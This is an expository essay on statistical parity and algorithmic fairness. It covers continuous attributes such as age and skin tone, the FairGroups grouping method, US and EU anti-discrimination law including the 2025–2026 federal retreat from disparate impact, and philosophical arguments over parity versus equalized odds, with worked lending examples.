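Cuts cause a different problem when a lender uses them to correct its decisions. Suppose the approval rate rises steadily with age, from 30% for the youngest applicants to 70% for the oldest. The younger half averages 40% and the older half 60%. The lender raises the approval rate by 10 percentage points at every age in the younger half and lowers it by 10 at every age in the older half, so that both halves average 50%.

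Applicants just below the median age now have a 60% chance of a loan and those just above it have a 40% chance, although their chances were practically the same before the correction. Applying just after passing the median age instead of just before therefore lowers someone's chance by 20 percentage points. Within each half, the approval rate still rises by 20 percentage points with age, but comparing the two halves doesn't reveal this.

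The correction does make the lender fairer overall, reducing the variance of the approval rate across ages (DPVar) from 0.0133 to 0.0033. Using more groups would shrink the jumps. With k equal groups, the jump at each boundary is 40/k points, or 4 points with ten groups. A correction that varies smoothly with age would have no jumps.

### Letting the data choose the cuts

Shilova and colleagues propose to choose the cuts that reveal the most unfairness. For a given number of groups K, their method looks for the grouping with the largest value of

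V = Σ P(A in group k) × ( P(Ŷ = 1 | A in group k) − P(Ŷ = 1) )²

This is the variance of the selection rate between groups. It is large when groups with many people have rates far from the overall rate. The method can also use recorded outcomes instead of the algorithm's outputs, to look for disparities already in the data.

With two groups, V depends only on the ordinary gap between selection rates and the sizes of the groups. If a share π of people is in the first group, the same steps as for GDP, with squares in place of absolute values, give

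V = π(1 − π) × gap²

Shilova and colleagues call this gap "disparate impact", although it is a difference and the four-fifths rule uses a ratio. The factor π(1 − π) is largest when the groups are equal in size. Without this factor, the method would tend to pick tiny groups. In Example A, the gap is widest when the younger group contains only the youngest applicant.

For a single cut in Example A, V is 0.04 × c(1 − c)(1 − 2c)². It reaches its maximum of 0.0025 when the cut separates the youngest or oldest 15% of applicants from everyone else. The ratio of approval rates is then 0.77, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule. With three groups, V is largest, at 0.0062, when the cuts separate the youngest 18% and the oldest 18% from the middle 64%. The lender then approves 60.5% of each outer group and 44.1% of the middle one.

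No grouping can raise V above DPVar, because averaging within groups only removes variation. In Example A, where DPVar is 0.008, the best single cut (K = 2) captures less than a third of it, and the best two cuts (K = 3) capture over three quarters. The choice of K therefore greatly affects how much of the problem a user sees. Shilova and colleagues leave that choice to the user and describe the search for the best value as future work.

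Their main algorithm, FairGroups, works as follows for an attribute with one dimension:

1. Divide the range of the attribute into many small intervals, and count the people and the positive outputs in each.
2. Add up the counts to get the selection rate between every pair of grid points, and store these rates in a table.
3. Go through every way of placing K − 1 cuts on the grid, calculate V from the table, and keep the cuts with the largest value.

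Fifty intervals and six groups give about 1.9 million combinations, and checking them all is feasible because each needs only a few look-ups. A faster alternative is to group intervals with similar selection rates using K-means, a standard clustering method. This is guaranteed to produce unbroken bands only if the selection rate always rises or always falls as the attribute increases. In Example A, K-means would put the youngest and oldest applicants in the same group.

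Shilova and colleagues first tested both algorithms on 50,000 artificial records in which the selection rate rose in five steps, from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared the results with the true steps using the Rand index, the share of pairs of records that both groupings put together or both keep apart. FairGroups scored 0.99 and K-means 0.97 when the attribute was evenly distributed, but 0.97 and 0.80 when most records lay near the middle of the range.

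### Skin tone in two sets of photographs

Photographs provide a harder test, because skin tone is a colour, with several dimensions. Shilova and colleagues measured it with a proprietary algorithm that estimates what a colour-measuring device would record. They used lightness L (from 0 for black to 100 for white), hue, and the individual typology angle, a measure from dermatology that combines lightness with the blue-yellow component b:

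ITA = arctan( (L − 50) / b ) × 180° / π

The data were 84,602 pictures of women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A neural network was trained to predict whether annotators had labelled each woman "attractive". Shilova and colleagues chose this label, which they describe as biased, purely for illustration. On average, the darker the women's skin, the less often they received the label. The researchers also applied the trained network to 26,906 pictures from a second collection, FFHQ, and reused the cuts they had found on CelebA.

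The usual alternatives are scales with fixed categories. The Fitzpatrick scale has six, designed to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and the Monk scale has ten. Shilova and colleagues object that such categories are the same for every task, and that annotators from different cultures may assign the same face to different categories. They tested a version of the Fitzpatrick scale with fixed cuts in ITA, but not the Monk scale. The table gives the variation in selection rates between groups.

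| Attribute | Grouping | CelebA | FFHQ, with cuts from CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness, 2 groups | Fixed cut at L = 60 | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| | K-means | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| | FairGroups | 0.079 | 0.097 |
| ITA, 6 groups | Fitzpatrick | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| | K-means | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| | FairGroups | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| Lightness and hue, 4 groups | Fixed cuts | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| | FairGroups | 0.084 | 0.102 |

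These numbers are probably standard deviations, although the paper labels them as variances. A variance of 0.045 between two groups would require a gap of at least 42 percentage points, but the paper describes both groups as close to the overall rate. If the numbers are standard deviations, the gap is at least 9 points for the fixed cut in lightness and at least 16 for FairGroups.

FairGroups is bound to come out ahead on CelebA, because it searches for the cuts that maximise this quantity. The FFHQ column is better evidence, because the cuts used there were borrowed from CelebA. They did almost as well as cuts fitted to FFHQ itself, which reached 0.101, 0.093 and 0.105. They beat the crude cuts by a large margin and the six Fitzpatrick categories by a modest one. With two dimensions, FairGroups also found a group whose selection rate was about 20 points below average, while the corresponding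 group under the fixed cuts looked average.

In a final experiment, Shilova and colleagues adjusted the network's scores so that their distributions were more similar across groups. They then computed the maximal correlation between predictions and ITA, a measure that does not depend on any grouping.

| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | Maximal correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.793 | 0.126 |
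| Fitzpatrick | 0.782 | 0.095 |
| K-means | 0.783 | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 0.781 | 0.039 |

This is the best evidence for the method. All three corrections lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but the one based on FairGroups removed 69% of the dependence, compared with 25% for the one based on the Fitzpatrick scale. The correction requires measuring the person's skin tone for every prediction. An American employer could not lawfully use it on hiring tests, because the 1991 ban on race-norming also covers adjustments by color.

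If every auditor uses the same fixed scale, such as the ten Monk categories, people can compare two systems directly and nobody can tailor the categories to a result. FairGroups finds different cuts for different systems, so it is more useful for finding problems than for ranking systems.

### The four-fifths rule and the age of 40

US employment law bans both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes disproportionate harm. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

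The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step. According to the text published by the EEOC, federal agencies will "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Smaller differences can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant. Machine learning researchers often turn this into a hard test. Bian and You's definition requires the marginalised group's selection rate divided by the privileged group's to be at least 0.8. Unlike the official rule, that version assumes that someone already knows which group is privileged.

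Neither skin tone nor age fits the four-fifths rule well. The purpose clause of the guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but the rule itself mentions only race, sex and ethnic group. Color is therefore a protected characteristic, but the rule provides no bands of skin tone to compare, and age appears in neither list.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. This single cut can hide discrimination in the same way as the midpoint in Example A. Suppose an employer has 100 workers under 40, 100 between 40 and 54, and 50 aged 55 or older. In a round of redundancies, it keeps 80% of the first group, 95% of the second and 50% of the third. It has then kept 120 of the 150 workers aged 40 or older, which is also 80%, so the retention rates on either side of the cut are equal.

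American courts have disagreed about whether the oldest workers can bring a disparate-impact claim as a separate subgroup. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit allowed workers over 50 to do so. Appeals courts for the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had rejected subgroup claims. One objection to such claims is that workers could choose whichever age cutoff makes the employer look worst.

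### The federal retreat since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 set the aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

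The legal argument for the retreat is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which the Justice Department issued on June 9, 2026. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional, because employers who fear liability for unequal rates will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It treats disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intent. On this reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and most selection procedures are presumed to pass. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. It also criticises racial categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" as arbitrary and overbroad, so the complaint about arbitrary groups applies to race as well as to continuous attributes.

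The opinion expressly leaves age aside. The Supreme Court extended disparate-impact liability to age in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). The Office of Legal Counsel sees less of a constitutional problem there because age is not one of the characteristics that receive the strictest constitutional protection.

Other agencies acted within months:

- In July 2026 the OPM, which manages federal personnel, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.
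- Also in July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers state the make-up of their workforce.
- The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* took effect on October 26. It removed the rules for federal contractors, which had contained their own copy of the four-fifths rule, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) shows.

The EEOC's guidelines are the largest remaining piece. The agency has split their repeal into two proceedings, one for the interpretive parts and one for record-keeping, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action on the interpretive parts in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. On June 24, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended the record-keeping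 requirements unchanged until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). Employers must therefore keep counting applicants by group under guidelines that the Justice Department considers unconstitutional.

Private lawsuits remain possible. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and, as Crowell & Moring point out, the Justice Department's opinion doesn't have the force of law. Repealing the guidelines would not change the statute either, since the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting (EEOC statement on its 2026 agenda). But workers would have to gather the evidence themselves, and the workforce reports that might help both sides would be gone. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this is the wrong time to retreat. Burrows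 regards the old law as one of the few existing tools against automated screening that rejects qualified people for reasons nobody can explain.

### New York City's audit rule

By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The audit compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, but does not cover age. The law sets no pass mark, so a ratio below 0.8 has no automatic consequence.

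For tools that select candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules use the median score of the whole sample as the cut-off. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median and divides it by the highest group's share. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores instead.

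The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. If an auditor applied them to age by splitting Example B at the median age, the two halves would have average scores of 53 and 59, a ratio of 0.90. But 35.4% of the younger half score above the overall median, compared with 64.6% of the older half, a ratio of 0.55. The ratio of averages also depends on the scale. Adding 100 points to every score would raise it to 0.96 without changing anyone's rank or the result of the median method.

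However, the median method tests parity at a single cut-off, which may not be the one the employer uses. In the earlier example, where one group scores 10 or 90 and the other 40 or 60, the published ratio is 1. Yet an employer who interviews only candidates scoring above 70 would interview nobody from the second group.

Few audits have reached the public. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. But the published ratios come from a small, self-selected group, so they can't show how hiring tools in general treat applicants. Enforcement has also been weak. In December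 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most systems that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 10, providers must examine the data used to train and test these systems for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Providers may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

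Shilova and colleagues cite the Act as a reason to measure fairness by group, which its text only partly supports. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups on which people will use it. But the Act contains no counterpart to the four-fifths rule, no list of age bands and no scale of skin tones. So a provider that wants to test its system for age bias has to decide whether to use bands and where to cut them.

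## The moral case for and against statistical parity

Full independence, mean parity and parity between age bands all rest on the assumption that outputs should not vary with the protected attribute. The lender with two groups could object to approving the same share of each, because according to its records 60% of applicants from group a would repay but only 30% from group b. Defenders of parity can give three answers, each of which needs its own premises: that the records are wrong, that the difference results from injustice, or that some goods should go equally to everyone whatever the differences.

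### Biased records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know about people from what it can measure. A college may want applicants with grit, but all it has is a survey in which applicants rate their own. The true qualities form what the paper calls the construct space, the measurements form the observed space, and the outputs form the decision space. Nobody can see the construct space, so anyone who calls a decision fair has to assume something about it. The paper describes two assumptions:

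- "What you see is what you get": the measurements closely match the true qualities.
- "We're all equal": the true qualities have almost the same distribution in every group, so any large difference in the measurements comes from the measuring.

The second assumption leads to parity. If two groups have the same true qualities but receive different decisions, some step between qualities and decisions has treated them differently. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are equal and the decisions satisfy parity, the process as a whole cannot distort the differences between groups much more than the differences within them. Without that assumption, parity can itself be discriminatory. If one group is better at the task, equal rates mean that some of its members will get worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

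*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses arrests as an example of biased records. Suppose that 30% of released prisoners reoffend in each of two groups, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are then 24% and 12%. An algorithm that predicts these records perfectly will label twice the share of people dangerous in the first group as in the second. It makes no errors when judged by the records, so it satisfies criteria that compare error rates, such as equalized odds, but comparing selection rates reveals the gap.

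Evidence that the records are biased doesn't by itself justify parity. If the true rates were 30% and 15%, the same policing would produce recorded rates of 24% and 6%. The records would exaggerate the difference, but labelling equal shares of both groups as dangerous would also be wrong.

### Past injustice

"We're all equal" can mean that groups have the same abilities today or that they had the same potential at birth. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) distinguishes the two. Suppose a bank's records show that women repay less often than men. One possible reason is that lenders have been more lenient with men who paid late, which is a measurement bias. Another is that women are more often single parents and so find it harder to repay. In that case the records are accurate, and the difference arose between birth and the loan application, which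 Hertweck and colleagues call "life's bias".

They argue that both kinds of bias can be unfair for the same reason:

1. The groups had the same potential at birth.
2. They now differ, or seem to differ, because of faulty measurement or unjust circumstances.
3. People are not responsible for either of these.
4. It is unfair to impose costs on people for things they are not responsible for.
5. The groups should therefore receive the same decisions.

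The second premise depends on a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is just only if the people concerned are responsible for it. Other philosophers accept some inequalities that nobody chose. For example, children whose parents read them bedtime stories may do better on tests, and the habit may be more common in some cultures than in others. Not everyone would call the resulting gap in scores unjust. Two people who agree on all the facts about a lender can therefore disagree about whether it owes its applicants parity.

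Even if the gap is unjust, it is not obvious that the lender should pay to correct it. *Relative notions of fairness*, from the same textbook as *Classification*, contrasts two ways of sharing the cost: the government can equalise people's chances from childhood at taxpayers' expense, or universities, employers and banks can make allowances when they select people. Taken to its logical conclusion, the second approach could require a bank to approve a large loan for someone who cannot repay it. The chapter argues that this approach is more reasonable for employers, who can train the people they hire, and for insurers, because many people would want them to ignore an applicant's existing illness.

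Hertweck and colleagues also reject the argument as a general rule, using a medical example. Children in two groups have the same innate risk of a severe disorder, but mothers in one group are poor because of discrimination and live near factories whose pollution raises the risk. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines. A test that perfectly predicts which children need the treatment selects a larger share of the poorer group. This violates parity, and the cause of the difference is plainly unjust. Yet every child gets the better of the two options. Parity would mean leaving a child who needs treatment without it or giving a healthy child migraines, and that child would have good reason to complain. Premises 1 to 4 can all be true here, but the conclusion is false, because equal decisions do not compensate anyone.

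### A good owed to everyone

The same paper gives an example that supports parity without relying on any injustice. After a flood, an algorithm decides where to send rescue drones. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs. A drone saves more people in the city, so an algorithm that maximises the number of lives saved leaves suburban residents with a much lower chance of rescue. Living in the suburbs is not a fault that could justify this difference, and everyone needs rescue equally. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that fairness requires giving both groups an equal chance of rescue.

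Giving everyone an equal chance of rescue can mean saving far fewer people. Suppose 900 people are stranded in the city and 100 in the suburbs, and there is time for 90 drone flights, each of which saves ten people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending every drone to the city saves 900 people. Equal chances would require about 43 flights to the city and 47 to the suburbs, saving about 47% of each group, or 474 people in total. Hertweck and colleagues accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved, and admit that this example is less robust than the medical one.

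The flood example also does little to favour parity over equal opportunity. If a positive outcome means needing rescue, everyone in the flood has one, and the two criteria are equivalent. The example shows that people with equal claims should have equal chances. The lender's applicants do not obviously have equal claims, since some of them would repay and others would not.

### Two models of biased data

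Del Barrio and colleagues try to derive the choice of criterion from the way bias enters the data. In their first model, the observed inputs X are a distorted version of fair inputs X*, and the outcome depends only on X*. Their example is an algorithm that has to tell wolves from dogs. Most of its pictures of wolves have snow in the background, so it learns to recognise snow. The attribute A is the snow, and the model's conditions are:

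X* is independent of A given Y, and Y is independent of A given X*

They consider statistical parity suitable for this model, but the conditions point to a different criterion. By the first condition, any output computed from X* is independent of the attribute given the outcome, which is equalized odds. Such an output generally violates parity if base rates differ. By the second condition, the best possible score, P(Y = 1 | X*), averages out to the base rate in every group:

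E[ P(Y = 1 | X*) | A = a ] = P(Y = 1 | A = a)

With the lender's base rates, this score would average 60% in group a and 30% in group b, so it would not even satisfy mean parity.

Together, the two conditions require X* to determine the outcome completely whenever base rates differ. Under the first, X* gives no further information about the attribute once Y is known, and under the second, Y gives none once X* is known. Suppose some value of X* occurs both among people who repay and among people who default. Group a's share of the people with that value must then equal both its share of repayers and its share of defaulters. Those two shares can be equal only if the base rates are equal. When base rates differ, therefore, no value of X* can occur with both outcomes, so the model assumes a perfect predictor that parity would forbid using.

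This would be odd in the case of the photographs. Suppose that 80 of 100 pictures with snow show wolves, and 20 of 100 pictures without snow do. A perfect algorithm would label 80 pictures in the first set and 20 in the second as wolves. To label 50 in each set as wolves, an algorithm would have to label 30 wolves as dogs and 30 dogs as wolves. Parity makes sense here only if the link between wolves and snow is an accident of how someone collected the training pictures, and wolves will appear equally often against every background in the pictures the algorithm later classifies. A perfect algorithm would then satisfy parity anyway.

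In the second model, a fair score Y* exists, but biased practices have turned it into the recorded outcome Y. The conditions are:

X is independent of A given Y, and Y* is independent of A given Y

Del Barrio and colleagues pair this model with equalized odds. But the first condition ensures that every output computed from X satisfies equalized odds, even one that reproduces the biased decisions exactly, so the criterion rules nothing out. They also describe the model as requiring predictions that are independent of the attribute, which is parity. Parity would be right if the fair score had the same distribution in every group, but with a yes-or-no outcome and unequal base rates, the second condition allows this only if Y* is independent of Y.

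The second model does not fit the arrest example either. Among people with no recorded offence, 8% of the heavily policed group and 20% of the other group have reoffended, so whether someone has reoffended still depends on their group once the record is known. Neither model, as written, justifies parity, because both omit the premise that the groups are equal in the quality that matters, which Friedler and colleagues state openly.

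### Rejecting a perfect predictor

Critics often point out that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. If the lender knew who would repay, it would approve 120 people from group a and 30 from group b. To approve the same number of people under parity, it would have to refuse 20 applicants from group a who would repay and approve 20 from group b who would default. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* concludes that imposing parity in such a case means choosing the wrong model. According to *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017), the standard objections are that parity is not meritocratic and reduces efficiency, and it may also discriminate against qualified candidates.

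The objection fails if the recorded outcome differs from the true one. The algorithm that perfectly predicted arrests predicted only what the police had done. Lenders don't have perfect predictors either, but an imperfect but accurate predictor will usually violate parity for the same reason.

A perfect prediction can also be a poor guide to what people deserve. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer who wants staff to stay indefinitely and work without interruption. Women who plan to have children are more likely to take leave or resign, so a perfect predictor of uninterrupted service would reject many of them. The chapter argues that applicants who have put the same effort into acquiring the necessary skills deserve the same chance at the job. On this view, the predictor is accurate but predicts something the employer should ignore. Parity between men and women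 would be one crude remedy, and changing what the algorithm predicts would be another.

In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examined the objections to parity made by Dwork and colleagues and by Hardt and colleagues, whose papers had persuaded many computer scientists to abandon it. Räz finds the case against parity "rather weak" and argues that it plays a distinctive role in judgements of fairness. The arrest example gives one reason to agree. Of the criteria discussed so far, only parity and its variants can be checked without recorded outcomes, so they remain usable when nobody trusts the records, though this advantage disappears when the records are sound.

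### Careless selection

Statistical parity constrains the share of each group that gets loans, but not which members get them. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes a hypothetical algorithm that accepts 80% of men on their merits but accepts women at random, each with an 80% chance. Carey and Wu call this problem laziness.

A lender can satisfy statistical parity and still harm group b. If it approves 50 of the 100 applicants from group b at random, about 15 will repay and 35 will default. In group a, 80 of the 100 approved applicants repay. The lender can then cite the default rates, 70% in group b and 20% in group a, as a reason to refuse group b in future. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also warn that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for parts of it, so an advertiser could show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups while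 choosing the members of one group who are least likely to respond.

One reply is that careless selection costs money. The lender could reduce defaults from 35 to as few as 20 by choosing the 50 most reliable applicants from group b. A profit-seeking lender therefore has a reason to choose carefully within each group, even under parity. This protection is weaker when selection costs little. For example, an employer could invite equal shares of men and women to interviews without intending to hire the women.

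Other criteria have the same weakness. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) notes that Räz had already shown this for sufficiency and equalized odds. The lender can satisfy equal opportunity by approving a random two thirds of group b, because it then approves two thirds of those who would repay, as in group a. Equalized odds rules out this trick, because random selection would also approve two thirds of the defaulters in group b, compared with a quarter in group a. But equalized odds would still allow the lender to approve only men from group b, as long as it approved the right numbers of repayers and defaulters. Sufficiency allows a score that is accurate for group a and assigns everyone in group b the same 30% chance of repaying.

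Dwork and colleagues' preferred definition, which requires similar treatment for similar individuals, can be manipulated too. Suppose an employer scores job applicants from 0 to 1, and a larger share of one group than of any other scores above 0.8. The employer can lower every score above 0.8 to 0.8. No two applicants' scores end up further apart, so the definition still holds, but a larger share of that group loses points. The objection therefore shows that parity, like its rivals, is not sufficient for fairness, but it does not show that parity is unnecessary.

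Parity can also hold despite unfairness that happens before or inside the algorithm. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that a bank would still satisfy parity if it discouraged a randomly chosen half of one group from applying. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes models that favour a group on one input and penalise it on another. The two biases cancel in the overall rates but still help or harm individual members of the group.

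### Loans that harm the borrower

The arguments for parity so far have mostly treated selection as a benefit. A loan benefits people who repay it, but those who default may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Liu and colleagues raised this objection in 2018.

Suppose that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises an applicant's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. At present the lender approves 25 people from group b, of whom 20 repay, and the group gains 500 points. To match the 50% approval rate of group a, the lender would have to approve 50. Even if it could identify all 30 people who would repay, the other 20 would default, and the group would lose 500 points, leaving it worse off than if nobody in it had received a loan. A smaller increase could help. If the lender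 could identify the ten repayers it now refuses, approving them would add another 500 points.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, build this point into the framework of Hertweck and colleagues. They add a step after the decision to record how much the decision helps or harms each person. If groups have equal potential and the decision is good for everyone who receives it, parity distributes the benefit equally. Their example is a job interview for which all the candidates are sufficiently qualified. For loans and medical treatment, where the benefit depends on the outcome, parity can distribute the benefit unequally. In one version of the medical case, a group has more disease because its members cannot get good food, and parity would require doctors to diagnose fewer of them.

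Even a universal benefit may be worth more to some groups than to others. An interview matters more to someone without a job, so equal interview rates do not give equal benefits if one group has higher unemployment. A lender might try to equalize approval rates by approving risky applicants at a higher interest rate, but group b would then pay more for its loans.

### Skin tone, age and income

These arguments depend on how the attribute has affected people's lives, whether or not it is continuous. *Relative notions of fairness* compares race and gender with left-handedness. A single employer who rejected left-handed people would be acting arbitrarily, but race and gender have restricted people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing all at once. Racial disadvantage also passes from parents to children. The case for parity therefore applies well to skin tone, which people inherit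 and cannot choose, and which has long been a basis for discrimination. If darker skin brings more discrimination, the argument applies along the whole scale, which has no natural dividing point.

Age is different because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. In Example A, the chance of a loan falls from 70% for the youngest applicants to 40% at the median age, then rises back to 70% for the oldest. If the policy never changed, and everyone applied equally often at every age, they would all have the same chance on average. Unequal treatment by age can therefore be equal treatment over a lifetime, which is not true of race. But lenders do change their policies, and some people die before their chances improve again. A loan at 70 also doesn't make up for one that someone needed at 40 to start a business. And the oldest applicants can't look forward to better treatment later.

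The argument from past injustice is weak for age. People born in different years may well have had the same potential at birth, but if a 50-year-old knows more about a job than a 25-year-old, the reason is usually experience rather than injustice. The argument fits some generational differences better, such as the lasting effects of starting work in a recession. The argument from biased records is stronger. Friedler and colleagues list years of experience as a common stand-in for job knowledge, and age as one for risk aversion. Both are unfair to a young applicant who learned quickly or is unusually cautious. Better measurements would correct this more directly than parity, which would also remove real differences.

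Income can be a legitimate reason for a decision. A lender that made approval independent of income would have to ignore one of the main factors in whether a person can afford the repayments. Ferrara raises a similar problem with indirect links. If a model's outputs vary with gender only because education does, and education is relevant to the task, the model is unfair under statistical parity, and correcting it may make it less useful.

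Applicants don't choose their parents' income, and it affects their schooling. One admissions policy that Friedler and colleagues describe treats college as a social equaliser and admits students from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. A low income can therefore be a fair reason to refuse a parent a loan, even if it would be unfair to refuse their child a college place because of it.

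For a continuous attribute such as age, the form of parity that follows also depends on the premise. Friedler and colleagues define "we're all equal" with the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions of ability. If this premise held exactly at every age, it would support full independence. *Relative notions of fairness* offers a weaker premise, that individual differences in ability and ambition cancel out within groups, and concludes that groups should receive equal benefits on average. For scores, this supports only mean parity.

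Either premise is easier to believe for a few broad age groups than for every exact age. People under 40 and people over 40 might be equally good at a job on average, because the younger group includes both beginners and experienced workers, and the older group includes both people at their peak and people past it. Even so, 20-year-olds might still be worse at the job than 39-year-olds. Someone who accepts the premise only for the two broad groups could consistently require parity between them and allow differences within each.

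## Conditioning on the outcome

Statistical parity compares everyone in one group with everyone in another, mixing people who would repay a loan with people who would default. Supporters of equal opportunity and equalized odds compare only people with the same outcome. In their view, a lender is fair if applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Approval rates may differ between groups, as long as the difference comes from different repayment rates.

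A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria, but it doesn't always satisfy parity. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a major advantage, because a prediction that matches what people do can hardly count as discrimination. They also argue that their criteria give lenders the right incentives. Without them, a lender that knows little about a small group can refuse most of its members, including people who would repay. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses money from its own ignorance instead, and it can reduce the loss by collecting better data.

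### Choosing cut-offs after training

Hardt and colleagues adjust how the lender uses the score, without changing how the algorithm is trained. Suppose the score sorts the 200 applicants from group a and the 100 from group b into four bands.

| Score band | Group a, would repay | Group a, would default | Group b, would repay | Group b, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (best) | 60 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
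| 3 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 9 | 14 |
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 6 | 42 |

The lender gains one unit from each repaid loan and loses one unit on each default. If it uses the same cut-off for everyone, it earns most by approving bands 3 and 4. It then approves 80% of the people in group a who would repay (96 of 120), but only 50% of those in group b (15 of 30).

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender can lower the cut-off for group b to band 2, which raises that group's rate to 80% (24 of 30). Raising the cut-off for group a to band 4 would also equalise the rates, at 50%, but would earn the lender less.

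Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among defaulters, which are now 20% in group a and 40% in group b. No pair of cut-offs meets both conditions unless the lender approves everybody or nobody, so the lender has to decide some cases at random. The most profitable solution keeps the cut-off for group b at band 2. In group a, the lender approves all of band 4 and a random 75% of bands 2 and 3.

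| Rule | Would repay, approved (a, b) | Would default, approved (a, b) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 81 |
| Equal opportunity | 80%, 80% | 20%, 40% | 76 |
| Equalized odds | 80%, 80% | 40%, 40% | 60 |

The lender approves no more of the people who would repay under equalized odds than under equal opportunity. The only change is that it also approves 16 more defaulters from group a. The score separates good risks from bad ones less well in group b, so equalized odds forces the lender to make decisions about group a that are as poor as those about group b.

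Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the attribute. They assumed that lending is profitable when at least 82% of borrowers avoid default. With a single cut-off, black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones, while under parity they were more likely to qualify. The single cut-off kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and parity 69.8%. Parity does not always reduce profit the most, since in the four-band example it would leave a profit of 73, more than equalized odds would.

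The adjustment requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. In American hiring tests, the ban on race-norming rules out this adjustment for race.

### Continuous attributes and outcomes

For a continuous attribute, equal opportunity requires the approval rate among people who would repay (the true positive rate) to be constant:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), for almost every a

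Del Barrio and colleagues define equalized odds by adding the same condition for Y = 0. Whether Example A satisfies these conditions depends on which applicants would repay. Suppose the base rate is 33% at the median age and rises to 83% for the youngest and oldest applicants, along the curve 1/3 + 2(a − 0.5)². A lender that, at every age, approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default has exactly the approval rates of Example A. Its decisions violate parity but satisfy equalized odds.

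If instead half of the applicants at every age would repay, and the lender cannot tell which half, the true positive rate at each age equals the approval rate and runs from 40% to 70%. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) measures such violations by the average gap between the true positive rate at each value of the attribute and the overall rate. Here the average gap is 0.077.

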